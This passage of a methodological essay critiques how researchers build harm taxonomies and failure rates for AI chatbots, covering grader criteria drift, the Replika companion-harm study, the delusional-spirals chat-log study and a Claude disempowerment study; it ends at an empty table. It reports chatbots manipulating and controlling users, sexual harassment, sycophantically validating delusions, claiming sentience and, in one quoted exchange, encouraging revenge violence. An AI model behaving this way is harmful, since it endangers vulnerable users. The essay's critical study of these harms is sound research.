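The study doesn't show that the later criteria were better, either. Changing the rule from "all" to "most" proper nouns was an improvement if the first rule was stricter than users needed, but if the entities were going into a database that accepts only names, the participants had lowered their standard to suit the model. Shankar and colleagues had no independent measure of what a good output was, so we can't tell from their data which of these happened.

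### Refinement or overfitting

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raised a less favorable interpretation in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five math teachers and ten lay people who had used such services, and gave each person three prompts from the relevant field. The participants wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised or added to them after seeing three outputs. Five language models did the same. All the groups kept producing criteria after seeing the outputs, and their criteria became more alike, often because the criteria described something the outputs already contained.

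The researchers asked whether this was genuine drift or closer to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. They worried most about overfitting in criteria written by language models, but they did not test for it. Their examples suggest that both happen. One dietitian added a criterion banning the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output recommended diets of that kind, applying professional knowledge to a mistake that the prompt gave no reason to expect. The same dietitian also asked for a bulleted list of foods, in a phase when clearly formatted outputs were prompting people in every group to add criteria about layout. One language model added the criterion that the response should identify multiplying both sides by 4 as the next step, which only restates how an output solved the equation.

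Evaluators can tell refinement from overfitting by applying the revised criteria to outputs that nobody saw during the revision, preferably from other inputs and another model. A real refinement should flag new outputs that users or experts, judging without the criterion, also consider bad. An overfitted criterion will rarely apply, or will flag outputs that they find acceptable. Another test is to have two groups develop criteria from different samples of the same system's outputs. Criteria that both groups arrive at are less likely to be accidents of one sample.

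Better agreement between graders would not settle the matter. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the wording of scoring rubrics made language-model judges agree more with each other but not with people. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) comes closer to the right test. Its rubric was developed on some of the models it was meant to evaluate, so the researchers checked it with Anthropic's models held out, then with OpenAI's, and also on 74 human conversations not used to develop it. On those conversations, the correlations between four judges ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, which shows that the judges could apply the rubric consistently to new material. It is not yet known whether people would give similar scores, and the paper lists a human trial as a next step.

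### Regrading after a definition changes

Even a clear improvement to a definition makes the failure count unreliable if the old grades stay in it. Suppose a hotel's chatbot answers guests' questions from an information sheet, and a grader counts "unsupported answers." The grader first defines these as answers that contradict the sheet, and finds 5 in the first 50 outputs. The grader then notices a reply that promises free late checkout, which the sheet doesn't mention. This doesn't contradict the sheet, but the hotel would have to honor the promise or disappoint the guest. The grader changes the definition to "states something the sheet does not support" and finds 12 failures in the next 50 outputs.

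| | First 50 | Next 50 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grades | 5 (10%), old definition | 12 (24%), new definition | 17 (17%), mixed |
| After regrading | 11 (22%), new definition | 12 (24%), new definition | 23 (23%), new definition |

The pooled rate of 17 percent combines contradictions in the first half with unsupported statements in the second, so it doesn't measure how often either occurs. The original grades also make the chatbot seem to have suddenly become much worse. When the grader regrades the first 50 using the new definition, the 5 contradictions still count and 6 unsupported promises are added. The overall rate is then 23 percent, with little difference between the halves.

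The first 50 outputs helped shape the new definition, so the 24 percent failure rate from the second 50 is a slightly less biased estimate, provided the grader made no further changes. It is also imprecise, since with 12 failures in 50, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 37 percent.

Regrading can introduce error because people often grade the same item differently the second time for no clear reason. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their overall ratings were only moderately consistent (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect), and the average rise of 0.44 points on a ten-point scale could be due to chance. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research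 papers, two annotators unknowingly labeled 80 items twice. One kept 61 of the original labels and the other kept 67. Some of the changed grades in the EvalGen study may have been inconsistency of this kind. Graders should hide the old grades when regrading, shuffle old and new outputs together, and include some repeats to measure this inconsistency.

Standards can also change without anyone rewriting a definition. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They used only pairs of models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes rating both answers bad averaged 17.1 percent, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address and after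 controlling for the type of prompt. Visitors who arrived later were harsher from their first vote, so grading on the site can't be the whole cause. The study can't determine whether people had raised their standards or were reading more closely. Either way, a team that counts "bad" outputs each month could see its failure rate rise while its system stayed the same.

In 2024, voters' choice of the better answer was stable, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the decisive votes. Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift in the "both are bad" votes by using other unchanged models as a reference, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A product team can do something similar by mixing a fixed set of old outputs into each new batch. If the failure rate on the old outputs rises, the grading has changed.

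Adding a second grader is not enough to detect every change in grading criteria. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) compared reviewers who scored recorded interviews conducted by an AI agent. Differences between fortnightly batches explained 1.4 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2 percent. Comparing two reviewers on the same batches reveals differences between them, but if both become stricter together, their scores fall just as they would if the agent had got worse.

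### The error-analysis routine

Product teams now have a standard routine that allows for criteria drift. Shreya Shankar, first author of the EvalGen paper, and Hamel Husain teach it in a course on evaluating AI products. In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) tell teams to collect representative traces, have a domain expert write free-form notes on them, group the notes, and count the failures in each group. In the guide's current version, revised in September 2026, the expert starts with a pool of about 100 traces and annotates at least 30 alone before an AI agent starts suggesting more. The review continues until saturation, which in this guide also requires the existing failure modes to stop changing.

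*Error Analysis*, a summary of Husain's instructions for coding agents, recommends five to ten categories, as Jarmak does. A fuller version of those instructions, skills.sh's *Error Analysis*, has the user label every trace against the finished categories before computing any failure rates. This is the regrading step from the hotel example, and it matters more than the number of categories. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, describes a tool that automates part of this step by checking earlier records whenever the reviewer finds a new pattern. Langfuse, which makes software for inspecting traces, publishes much the same steps for its users.

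The routine's counts are unsuitable as failure rates for the whole product for two reasons. Beginners record only the first failure in each trace, so the counts understate failures that tend to come late. And once the agent starts searching for traces that resemble failures the expert has already described, those failures will be more common in the pool than in ordinary use. New kinds of failure may also stop appearing because the agent is looking for old ones. Estimating the product's failure rates still requires a fresh random sample.

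Husain calls writing a rubric before looking at any data a common mistake. Szymanski and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for domain experts, having them write criteria from the prompt alone so that the outputs can't narrow what they look for. No controlled comparison supports either recommendation. A team can get most of the benefit of both by having an expert write a short list of criteria first, keeping a dated copy, and then reading traces and taking free-form notes. Any criteria in the notes that weren't on the original list came from reading the outputs, and those are the ones to test on new outputs.

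*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, accepts that people discover criteria by reading outputs, but points out that scoring also requires combining those criteria into rules that cover every input, including the awkward ones.

Reporting standards have begun to cover these changes. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for researchers who use language models as judges. Two of them cover whether the researchers changed the evaluation criteria after tuning the judge and how they decided to stop refining. The paper also recommends a pilot phase, in which researchers revise the criteria on a small sample before scoring everything else. This confines most of the drift to outputs that can be left out of the final count, and gives researchers less room to choose a definition after seeing which one gives the better result.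 The cards are voluntary, and none of the questions covers whether anyone regraded the earlier outputs.

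## Harm categories drawn from companion and chatbot conversations

In each of the studies so far, the AI system had a task, such as writing a chess program or listing the entities in a tweet, and a failure was a departure from that task. When people talk to chatbots for company, comfort or romance, there is no task to check the replies against, so researchers need another standard for how a chatbot should behave. Two recent studies took part of that standard from theories about people, one from research on close relationships and the other from psychiatry. Both used conversations that someone had chosen to post or report, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for chatbot conversations in general.

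### The Replika taxonomy

Replika is an app, launched in 2017, in which users create a chatbot to be their friend, partner or confidant. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected six years of posts, up to March 2023, from r/replika, the largest Reddit forum for its users. Many posts included screenshots of conversations. The team extracted the text with software and identified the speakers by which side of the screen each message was on. After discarding images without usable text, they had 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users, and they paired each excerpt with the post it came from. An excerpt usually contains a few exchanges, chosen by the user.

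The researchers drew 2,000 excerpts at random to build a codebook. The first version was deductive, taking categories such as emotional harm, interpersonal harm, loss of agency and financial loss from existing taxonomies of AI harm. Two researchers separately coded 400 excerpts with it, noting any problems it didn't cover, and found that it fitted the excerpts badly.

One fault was that the categories described outcomes, and an excerpt often doesn't show how the chatbot's words affected the user. The other was that the old taxonomies dealt mostly with AI systems that do jobs for people, so they had no categories for manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the codebook around the chatbot's behavior and borrowed concepts from research on human relationships, including disregard, manipulation, dominance and infidelity. In one excerpt, a user says their daughter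 was bullied, and Replika remarks that it is Monday and time to go back to work. A coder can see disregard in that reply but would have to guess how much it hurt the user.

The revised codebook had 12 categories of behavior, and a thirteenth was added later. According to one passage in the paper, the second round of coding produced the extra category, but according to another, the same two researchers found no new codes when they coded a second set of 400 excerpts. They then split the remaining 1,200 between them, found nothing new, and concluded that they had reached saturation. That is a fairly long run without a new category, though people applying a finished codebook have less reason to notice what is missing from it.

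The 13 behaviors fall under six broader categories. The shares below are of all the excerpts counted as harmful.

| Category | Share | Behaviors within it |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial behavior (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| Mis/disinformation | 18.7% | No subdivision |
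| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse (6.4%), biased opinion (3%) |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Substance abuse (4.5%), self-harm and suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | No subdivision |

The counts behind these shares add up to 10,314, although the text of the paper gives 10,371 harmful excerpts. The counts don't overlap, so each excerpt seems to count under a single behavior even if it shows several. For example, a user asks whether to leave work early, and Replika answers yes, "because you want to spend more time with me." The paper labels this reply control, but it could reasonably have been labeled manipulation, because the definitions separate the two by whether the pressure is open or covert, and this reply is a bit of both.

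Zhang and colleagues also sorted the chatbot's part in a harmful exchange into four roles, based on who started the harmful behavior and whether the chatbot took part in it directly or only encouraged or allowed it.

| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot starts it** | Perpetrator: Replika insults the user unprompted | Instigator: Replika brings up drug use and makes it sound appealing |
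| **User starts it** | Facilitator: the user wants to drink heavily and Replika offers to help | Enabler: the user mentions suicide and Replika responds with enthusiasm |

The team took the second question from an earlier framework for how AI can corrupt human behavior and added the first. They wanted the roles to help assign responsibility, so it matters who started an exchange. But users choose where a screenshot begins, so if Replika's first visible message is a threat, the user may have asked for it earlier. This happened on r/replika, where a popular challenge was to hand the chatbot an imaginary gun or knife and see what it did. The paper reports no counts for the roles and no measure of whether two coders would agree on them.

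For the behaviors, the paper does report agreement between the two coders, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.67 "across all harm categories" on the second set of 400 excerpts. Judging by the rate in the full 2,000, about 90 of those 400 excerpts would have been harmful, including only two or three that involved infidelity. As with MAST, the kappa is therefore very weak evidence of agreement on the rare categories.

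GPT-4o labeled the other 33,390 excerpts, using the definitions and an example of each behavior. Its kappa against the human labels on the 2,000 was 0.66. The human coders found harm in 454 of the 2,000, or 22.7 percent, but the share in the full collection is 29.3 percent. The random sample is too large for chance to explain the gap, so GPT-4o probably labeled excerpts harmful more readily than the human coders did. At the human rate, the collection would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts instead of over 10,000. The team checked 30 of the excerpts GPT-4o had put in each category, with a kappa of 0.75. That check can find false alarms and wrong categories, but not harmful excerpts that GPT-4o missed.

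### Other researchers apply the Replika categories

In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) used eight of the 13 behaviors as labels for posts from the same forum, dated January 2021 to January 2026. They were building a dataset to test language models as judges of companion chatbots. Six models screened 43,851 excerpts, and one person labeled 2,123 of those that most of the models had flagged.

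The annotator's labels agreed with the majority vote of 20 models at a kappa of 0.59. The annotator then reviewed the labels with the models' answers in view, and the revised labels became the benchmark's correct answers. This somewhat favors the models being tested, because they are the same 20 whose votes the annotator saw. Even so, the highest precision any of them reached on manipulation was 75 percent, meaning that a quarter of the conversations it labeled manipulation had a different correct label. This category requires deciding whether a chatbot is influencing someone covertly, which is often unclear from a few lines of chat.

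Role-play caused a different problem. In one conversation that Ren and colleagues print, the user's character is dragged away screaming while a group of captors start attacking each other. Some models classified this as physical aggression, but the correct answer in the benchmark is "no harm" because the user and the chatbot were playing out a story. Yet the definition of physical aggression, which comes from the Replika taxonomy, covers a chatbot that "simulates" violence, and Zhang and colleagues found most of their cases in role-play. In some of those cases the user was plainly upset, which may be the difference, but the definition of physical aggression, unlike that of sexual misconduct, doesn't mention the user's reaction.

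Sexual behavior also makes up a larger share of the new dataset. It accounts for about 48 percent of all the conversations, 465 of which are harmless, against 16.3 percent of the harmful excerpts in the original study. Part of the increase comes from leaving out five behaviors, since sexual misconduct was already 28 percent of the original cases among the eight that Ren and colleagues kept. They also broadened the definition to include sexual conversations that the user enjoyed, which the original had mostly excluded, and favored conversations on which four of the six screening models agreed and two did not. So much of the imbalance follows from the definition and the filter that it doesn't show how common each problem naturally is, although they write that it does.

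### The delusional-spirals inventory

In 2025, newspapers began reporting on people who, over long conversations with a chatbot, had come to believe that it was conscious or that they had made a world-changing discovery together. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat logs of 19 such people for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Some volunteered through a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization, and journalists referred a few. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

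The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. One participant supplied 121,415 messages and another only 125, and the two longest logs account for almost half the total. The main percentages are therefore averages across participants, with each person counting equally.

Unlike the Replika team, Moore and colleagues started by reading the logs. Five of them read samples, as well as all three of the complete logs they had at the time. They drafted themes and refined them with a psychiatrist on the team. At the same time, they drew on clinical material about how delusions usually appear: the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale and the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, which clinicians use to rate psychotic symptoms, and the criteria in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The inventory therefore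 combines themes from the logs and from psychiatry.

The researchers began with 53 codes and ended with 28, choosing them to balance how worrying a behavior was against how common it was in the logs. Each code applies to one message, either the user's or the chatbot's, and comes with examples of what does and doesn't count.

| Group | Codes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6 | The chatbot praises the user's idea; it gives the user or the idea cosmic importance |
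| Relationship | 4 | The user or the chatbot expresses romantic interest or friendship |
| Delusional content | 8 | The chatbot claims to be sentient; the user states an impossible belief |
| Harm to self or others | 8 | The user expresses suicidal thoughts; the chatbot discourages or facilitates violence |
| Mental health | 2 | The user describes feeling isolated; the user reports a diagnosis |

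Over three rounds of refinement, the researchers and a language model annotated the same messages, and the team revised the codebook where the two disagreed. The process resembles the MAST team's discussions, except that one annotator was a machine. The final wording therefore partly reflects what a language model could follow. Nearly every definition ends with a long list of exclusions, such as poems the chatbot wrote for the user to send to someone else.

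Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well each code fitted it, using the three preceding messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. For the codes about harm and a few others, the team required at least 9 to reduce false alarms. Different cutoffs would give different counts.

### How reliable the labels are

The team tested the labels on 560 messages, 20 for each code. Half were messages Gemini had marked as matches, and half were random. Three of the researchers rated each message without seeing Gemini's answer. Their agreement was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters. Cohen's kappa between Gemini and the human majority was 0.566.

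Moore and colleagues describe this as good agreement, comparable to their own. But kappa treats the two kinds of error alike, and Gemini's errors were nearly all of one kind. It missed only 8 of the 191 matches that the human majority had found, and added 116 that the majority rejected. The random half of the sample is the better guide to what happens across whole logs. There Gemini marked 49 messages as matches and the humans 25. If that holds generally, the percentages in the paper could be nearly twice what the researchers would have found by hand. They can't be corrected with a single factor, though, because the codes differ so much:

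| Code | Agreement among humans | Gemini against human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.600 | 0.898 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 0.792 | 0.886 |
| Chatbot gives the user or the ideas grand significance | 0.167 | 0.237 |
| Chatbot expresses friendship | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 0.880 | 0.300 |

With 20 messages per code, these values are rough, but they still help in deciding which findings to trust. The human raters could hardly agree on what "grand significance" is, so the problem there is probably the definition. They agreed very well on what counts as facilitating violence, but Gemini applied that code too freely. The majority accepted only 3 of the 10 messages it had marked. All the raters were also the paper's authors and knew the codebook, so, as with MAST, we don't know how well outsiders would apply it.

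### What the logs contained

The finding that received the most attention is how often the chatbots were sycophantic. The figure is over 80 percent of their messages in the paper's introduction, but "more than 70%" in the caption of the chart the introduction refers to. Moore and colleagues repeat the lower figure in their online summary, so it is safer to cite. Part of the difference might come from one code, the chatbot's claim to a unique connection with the user, which is listed under sycophancy in the text but under relationships in the table of counts.

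Both figures sound more alarming than the codes behind them. The most common code, positive affirmation, applies to 65 percent of chatbot messages, and its definition includes remarks like "Great idea." Such remarks would also be common when people use a chatbot to plan a holiday. The finding that more than 45 percent of all messages show signs of delusions is similar, because the most common code in that group covers metaphysical themes in the chatbot's messages, including astrology and souls. The stricter code, for users who state impossible or wildly implausible beliefs as true, applies to 15.5 percent of user messages.

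After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to do the same within three messages, and also more likely to claim sentience. The paper gives the first increase as 7.4 times, which must be a ratio of odds, not probabilities, because romantic messages from the chatbot are common enough in these logs that 7.4 times the baseline probability would be over 100 percent. The probability itself perhaps doubled or tripled. Part of that increase arises because the baseline includes participants whose chats were never romantic. Conversations also continued more than twice as long on average after a romantic message. Moore and colleagues present this as a correlation. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are settling in for a long talk may be more likely to turn romantic.

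All 19 participants expressed romantic interest according to the results, but only 15 did according to the recommendations. The lower figure may include only participants who did so in at least five messages, since the table of counts lists 15 of them.

For the third finding, about crises, two researchers checked every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 suicidal and 82 violent messages. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. After violent messages, it encouraged violence in 33.3 percent of cases according to the chart, the introduction and the online summary, but in 17 percent according to the results section. The 17 percent may be a slip, since the chatbot *discouraged* violence in 16.7 percent of cases.

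Neither number deserves much weight. The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but not the chatbot's replies, and Gemini was wrong in 7 cases out of 10 when it applied the code for facilitating violence. Only two participants sent more than four violent messages, so "a third of cases" mostly describes what happened to two people. The quoted exchanges are stronger evidence. When one user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend, the chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. This exchange shows that a widely used chatbot gave such a reply at least once, regardless of how reliable the coding is.

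### What a selected sample can show

The posted screenshots and donated logs in these two studies can show that a behavior exists, what it looks like, and sometimes how the user reacted. Someone designing a safety test for companion chatbots might not think to check for jealousy or infidelity without reading the Replika taxonomy. Neither collection can show how common these behaviors are among users in general.

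The 29.3 percent is a share of the Replika excerpts that people posted, not of all Replika conversations, and people post what they find funny, touching or disturbing. This probably makes harmful behavior look more common than it was. But harms that are embarrassing or painful to show in public may look less common than they were, so the low share for self-harm and suicide doesn't show that these harms were rare. The ranking of the categories may be skewed for the same reasons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who post may differ from other users.

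The delusion logs are a stronger case of selection, because the researchers chose them by their outcome. Every participant had reported harm, and the team excluded logs that did not appear to show delusions. A sample like this has no comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chatbots flatter users who become deluded in 70 percent of their messages. Two very different situations are compatible with that:

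| | Flattery toward users who become deluded | Flattery toward everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 70% | 70% |
| Situation B | 70% | 20% |

In situation A, the chatbot flatters users whether or not they are deluded, while in situation B, flattery is associated with delusion and might contribute to it. Someone who reads only the logs of deluded users (the first column) can't tell which situation applies.

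Selecting by outcome can also create patterns within the sample. Moore and colleagues noticed that some participants had romantic relationships with the chatbot, while others had platonic ones in which they made fanciful scientific discoveries together. Suppose that romance and amateur physics are unrelated among ordinary users and that each sometimes leads to delusions. Among people with delusions, those who had no romance are then more likely to have become delusional through physics, so the two will look like alternatives. The groups may well be real, but we can't establish that from 19 logs chosen because they involved delusions.

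A later study, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much selection matters. The researchers fixed the definitions of eight risky behaviors, such as claiming emotions or asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, before building software to detect them. They ran it on 6,237 chatbot replies from the same population of deluded users and 10,066 from WildChat, a large collection of general conversations. Their preferred detector, which uses a simple classifier to pick out candidates and a language model to confirm them, flagged 14.9 percent of the first set and 1.5 percent of the second.

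The size of that gap is uncertain, because the four detectors tested give ratios from about 9 to over 50. The 1.5 percent figure is also odd, since the preferred detector should flag a reply only if the language model does too, and the language model alone flagged 0.4 percent. WildChat also used older models than most of the delusion logs, so the choice of users doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, every detector found the behaviors many times more often in the logs chosen for harm, so the rate in those logs would greatly overstate the typical rate for chatbots. Estimating a typical rate requires a sample of ordinary traffic, which the study of user disempowerment in the next section has.

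### What the selection left out of the inventory

Selection affects the list of categories as well as the counts. When Moore and colleagues cut their codes from 53 to 28, a rare behavior could stay if it was alarming enough, as suicidal thoughts did with 69 messages, but behaviors that were both rare and mild were unlikely to stay. This is sensible for describing what was typical and serious in these logs, but it makes the inventory less useful to someone looking for early signs of trouble, which might be rare and mild. The paper doesn't list the original 53 codes, so readers can't tell which ones the team dropped and which it merged.

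Leaving out logs without delusions probably had a larger effect. Some people must have taken a strange idea to a chatbot and dropped it after the chatbot questioned it. Their logs would show no delusion, or only a brief one, and would be unlikely to reach a support group. The inventory has codes for a chatbot discouraging suicide and violence, and for explaining away evidence against the user's belief, but none for questioning the belief, so the 28 codes would not help an engineer learn what stops a spiral.

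The Replika taxonomy has its own gap, which comes from its unit of analysis. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) studied the same subject without coding any conversations. They collected possible harmful traits from news of real incidents, expert discussions and science fiction, included any that their group found plausible, and reasoned about what might cause each trait and what harm it might do. One trait they describe is that a relationship with an AI companion has no natural end. They illustrate it with an r/replika post from about 2022, whose author had stopped talking to the chatbot for a day because they worried about what would happen to it if they were no longer there.

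The post comes from the forum and period that Zhang and colleagues studied, but it would not fit any of their 13 behaviors. Nothing the chatbot wrote in it was abusive, false or dismissive. The problem is the relationship as a whole, which an excerpt of a few lines cannot show. Knox and colleagues' approach has the opposite weakness. They acknowledge that most of their causal links are untested hypotheses.

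### Description or classification?

Moore and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They write that their inventory is meant to describe what happened to their participants and can't be used to classify conversations as delusional or not. They point out that several of the codes also apply to harmless chats.

This is a fair defense of the inventory, and it answers the objection about the missing comparison group as long as nobody draws comparisons. The paper departs from it somewhat by recommending that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic or platonic interest in users, and by suggesting that companies or regulators could use the inventory to flag worrying conversations, which is a form of classification. Moore and colleagues warn about false positives and want people to review whatever the tool flags, but nobody can know how many harmless conversations it would flag without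 testing it on some.

The recommendation about romance may still be right, since one could argue that a chatbot shouldn't profess love whether or not this leads to delusions. But the logs can't show that fewer people would become deluded if chatbots stopped doing so.

Such caveats also tend to disappear when other publications report the findings. *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), an article from Stanford HAI, the university institute that helped fund the work, says the spirals "derive from" a few hallmarks, including a chatbot that encourages grandeur. The paper reports these only as common features of 19 people's logs. The article also describes the material as 19 conversations, but the logs contain thousands.

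### How inductive the two studies were

Neither study derived its categories from the data alone, but even grounded theory doesn't require that. A more useful question is which parts of each taxonomy could change in response to the data.

Reading 400 excerpts led the Replika study's team to abandon a codebook based on published taxonomies. The excerpts showed that the team needed categories for disregard, dominance and infidelity, but these were already concepts in research on couples, and the replacement categories came largely from that theory. The four roles draw even less on the data. They come from two yes-or-no questions, which always produce four boxes, so finding an example for each doesn't show that the boxes are the natural way to divide the cases.

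The borrowed words also carry assumptions. Infidelity between people involves a promise and somebody who breaks it. When Replika writes that it has a crush on someone else, it may only be reproducing a pattern in its training data. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid these assumptions by defining infidelity as behavior that "may be seen as cheating," which leaves the judgment to the user. The hurt users described was real in any case, and a more neutral term might have hidden why they felt it.

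The delusion inventory is closer to inductive coding, since the team read the conversations first and, by its own account, used the clinical scales for inspiration. Many codes, such as the chatbot's claim that other people admire the user, look like things the team could only have learned from the logs. The clinical influence is clearest in the codes about delusion, where it creates a validity problem. The diagnostic manual defines a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change despite contrary evidence. A clinician can test for that in an interview, but an annotator who sees one message and the three before it usually can't, so the code relies on how implausible the belief is instead. Someone who proposes a theory of faster-than-light travel one evening and abandons it the next morning would get the same label as someone who has given up a career for it.

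The researchers had no diagnoses for their participants, and they chose the term "AI delusions" over "AI psychosis" because it refers to a symptom, not an illness. Some evidence of how firmly people held their beliefs comes from outside the coded messages. Journalists had investigated several of the cases, and Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had experienced such spirals, many of them participants in the log study. This evidence supports the claim that the spirals happened, but it doesn't help an annotator decide how to code a single message.

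Neither paper records, for each code, whether it came from reading conversations or from theory. An extra column in the codebook could record this. Readers could then check whether the codes from theory had as many clear cases as the others, and whether raters without training in psychiatry or relationship research could apply them.

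## Defining the harm first: the study of user disempowerment

Reading conversations until categories form works badly when a failure is rare. In ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, one of the serious harms described below occurs in about 1 conversation in 1,300. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 93 percent chance of seeing no case of it, and without a case they would have no reason to create a category. Logs selected for harm, like those of the deluded users, contain plenty of cases, but researchers can't use them to estimate how common the harm is. To count a rare harm in ordinary traffic, researchers need to define it before they start reading.

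### The argument for fixing the concept

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for defining the harm first, using a four-level scheme from the social sciences. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "demeaning." The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer can see. The measurement instruments are the procedures that apply the definition, such as annotator guidelines or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). The measurements are the numbers these procedures produce.

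The main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then look in linguistics and social psychology for patterns that mark demeaning text, like comparing a group to animals or to a disease. The measure is the number of times these patterns occur in an output. The researchers settle all this before they decide who will do the counting and write the guidelines.

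Other people can then object to each step separately. A person with a disability might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational," without knowing how the classifier works. An auditor might find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total, without having an opinion on what is demeaning. If a team goes straight from a word to a test, these two kinds of mistake are hard to tell apart. Wallach and colleagues say this happened with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping. The tests' definitions were so broad that crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group is a stereotype.

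This is a better argument for defining the harm first than the familiar one, that fixing definitions in advance stops researchers from adjusting them to suit the results. The objection about "inspirational" makes sense only because the list of patterns is supposed to cover a concept, demeaning text. If a category only summarizes what an analyst found in one sample, critics have no such concept to check it against.

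Wallach and colleagues accept that researchers often have to refine a definition, citing cost and feasibility as reasons. Criteria drift, as in the EvalGen study, is another reason. The definition is still worth writing down, because if a team then changes "all entities must be proper nouns" to "most," others can see that the concept has changed and ask whether the change was justified.

### What counts as disempowerment

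Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took roughly this approach in *Who's in Charge?*. Their background concept was the worry that people will lose control over their own lives as they rely more on AI. They narrowed it to "situational disempowerment," which a person suffers to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

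The paper illustrates this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince the person that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into putting the economy first when they care more about nature. Or it might write a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

Under the definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has lost a skill but isn't disempowered. Someone who defers to another person's judgment isn't disempowered either, unless this leads to false beliefs or to choices at odds with their values.

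A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the team mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that the conversation could lead to disempowerment. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest. Disempowerment is *actualized* when the person adopts a false belief or acts against their values. The team looked for signs of this in the conversation, such as regret at having followed the chatbot's advice.

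For each kind of potential, they defined four levels, shortened here:

| Level | Reality distortion | Value judgment distortion | Action distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The chatbot gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings | The chatbot helps users work out their own values | The user makes the decisions |
| Mild | The chatbot flatters, or lets a minor error pass | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | The user asks for direction on minor decisions |
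| Moderate | The chatbot validates questionable beliefs | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user regularly asks it what to do |
| Severe | The chatbot confirms delusions or invents information | The user hands over moral judgment systematically | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

The full instructions add examples and exclusions. Incorrect code doesn't count as reality distortion, and neither does role-play that the user knows is role-play. If a student hands in a science paper that the chatbot wrote, that isn't action distortion, but handing in an ethics paper it wrote is a mild case because the subject involves values. These examples let readers see where the line is, even if they would draw it elsewhere.

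The wording also complicates comparisons between chatbots, because one could score worse than another due to who uses it. Reality distortion depends mainly on what the chatbot does, while the other two depend heavily on what the user does. For example, a user who keeps asking for verdicts on trivial matters can cause a "mild" rating for value judgment distortion even if the chatbot responds appropriately.

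Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors," which they expected to make disempowerment more likely without being harms themselves. The factors are the user's treatment of the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a mental health crisis.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The main sample was 1,499,397 random consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with little bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 on every scale. When it found moderate or severe disempowerment potential, it also looked for signs of actualized disempowerment.

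| | Severe potential | Moderate or severe conversations in the cluster analysis | Actualized |
|---|---|---|---|
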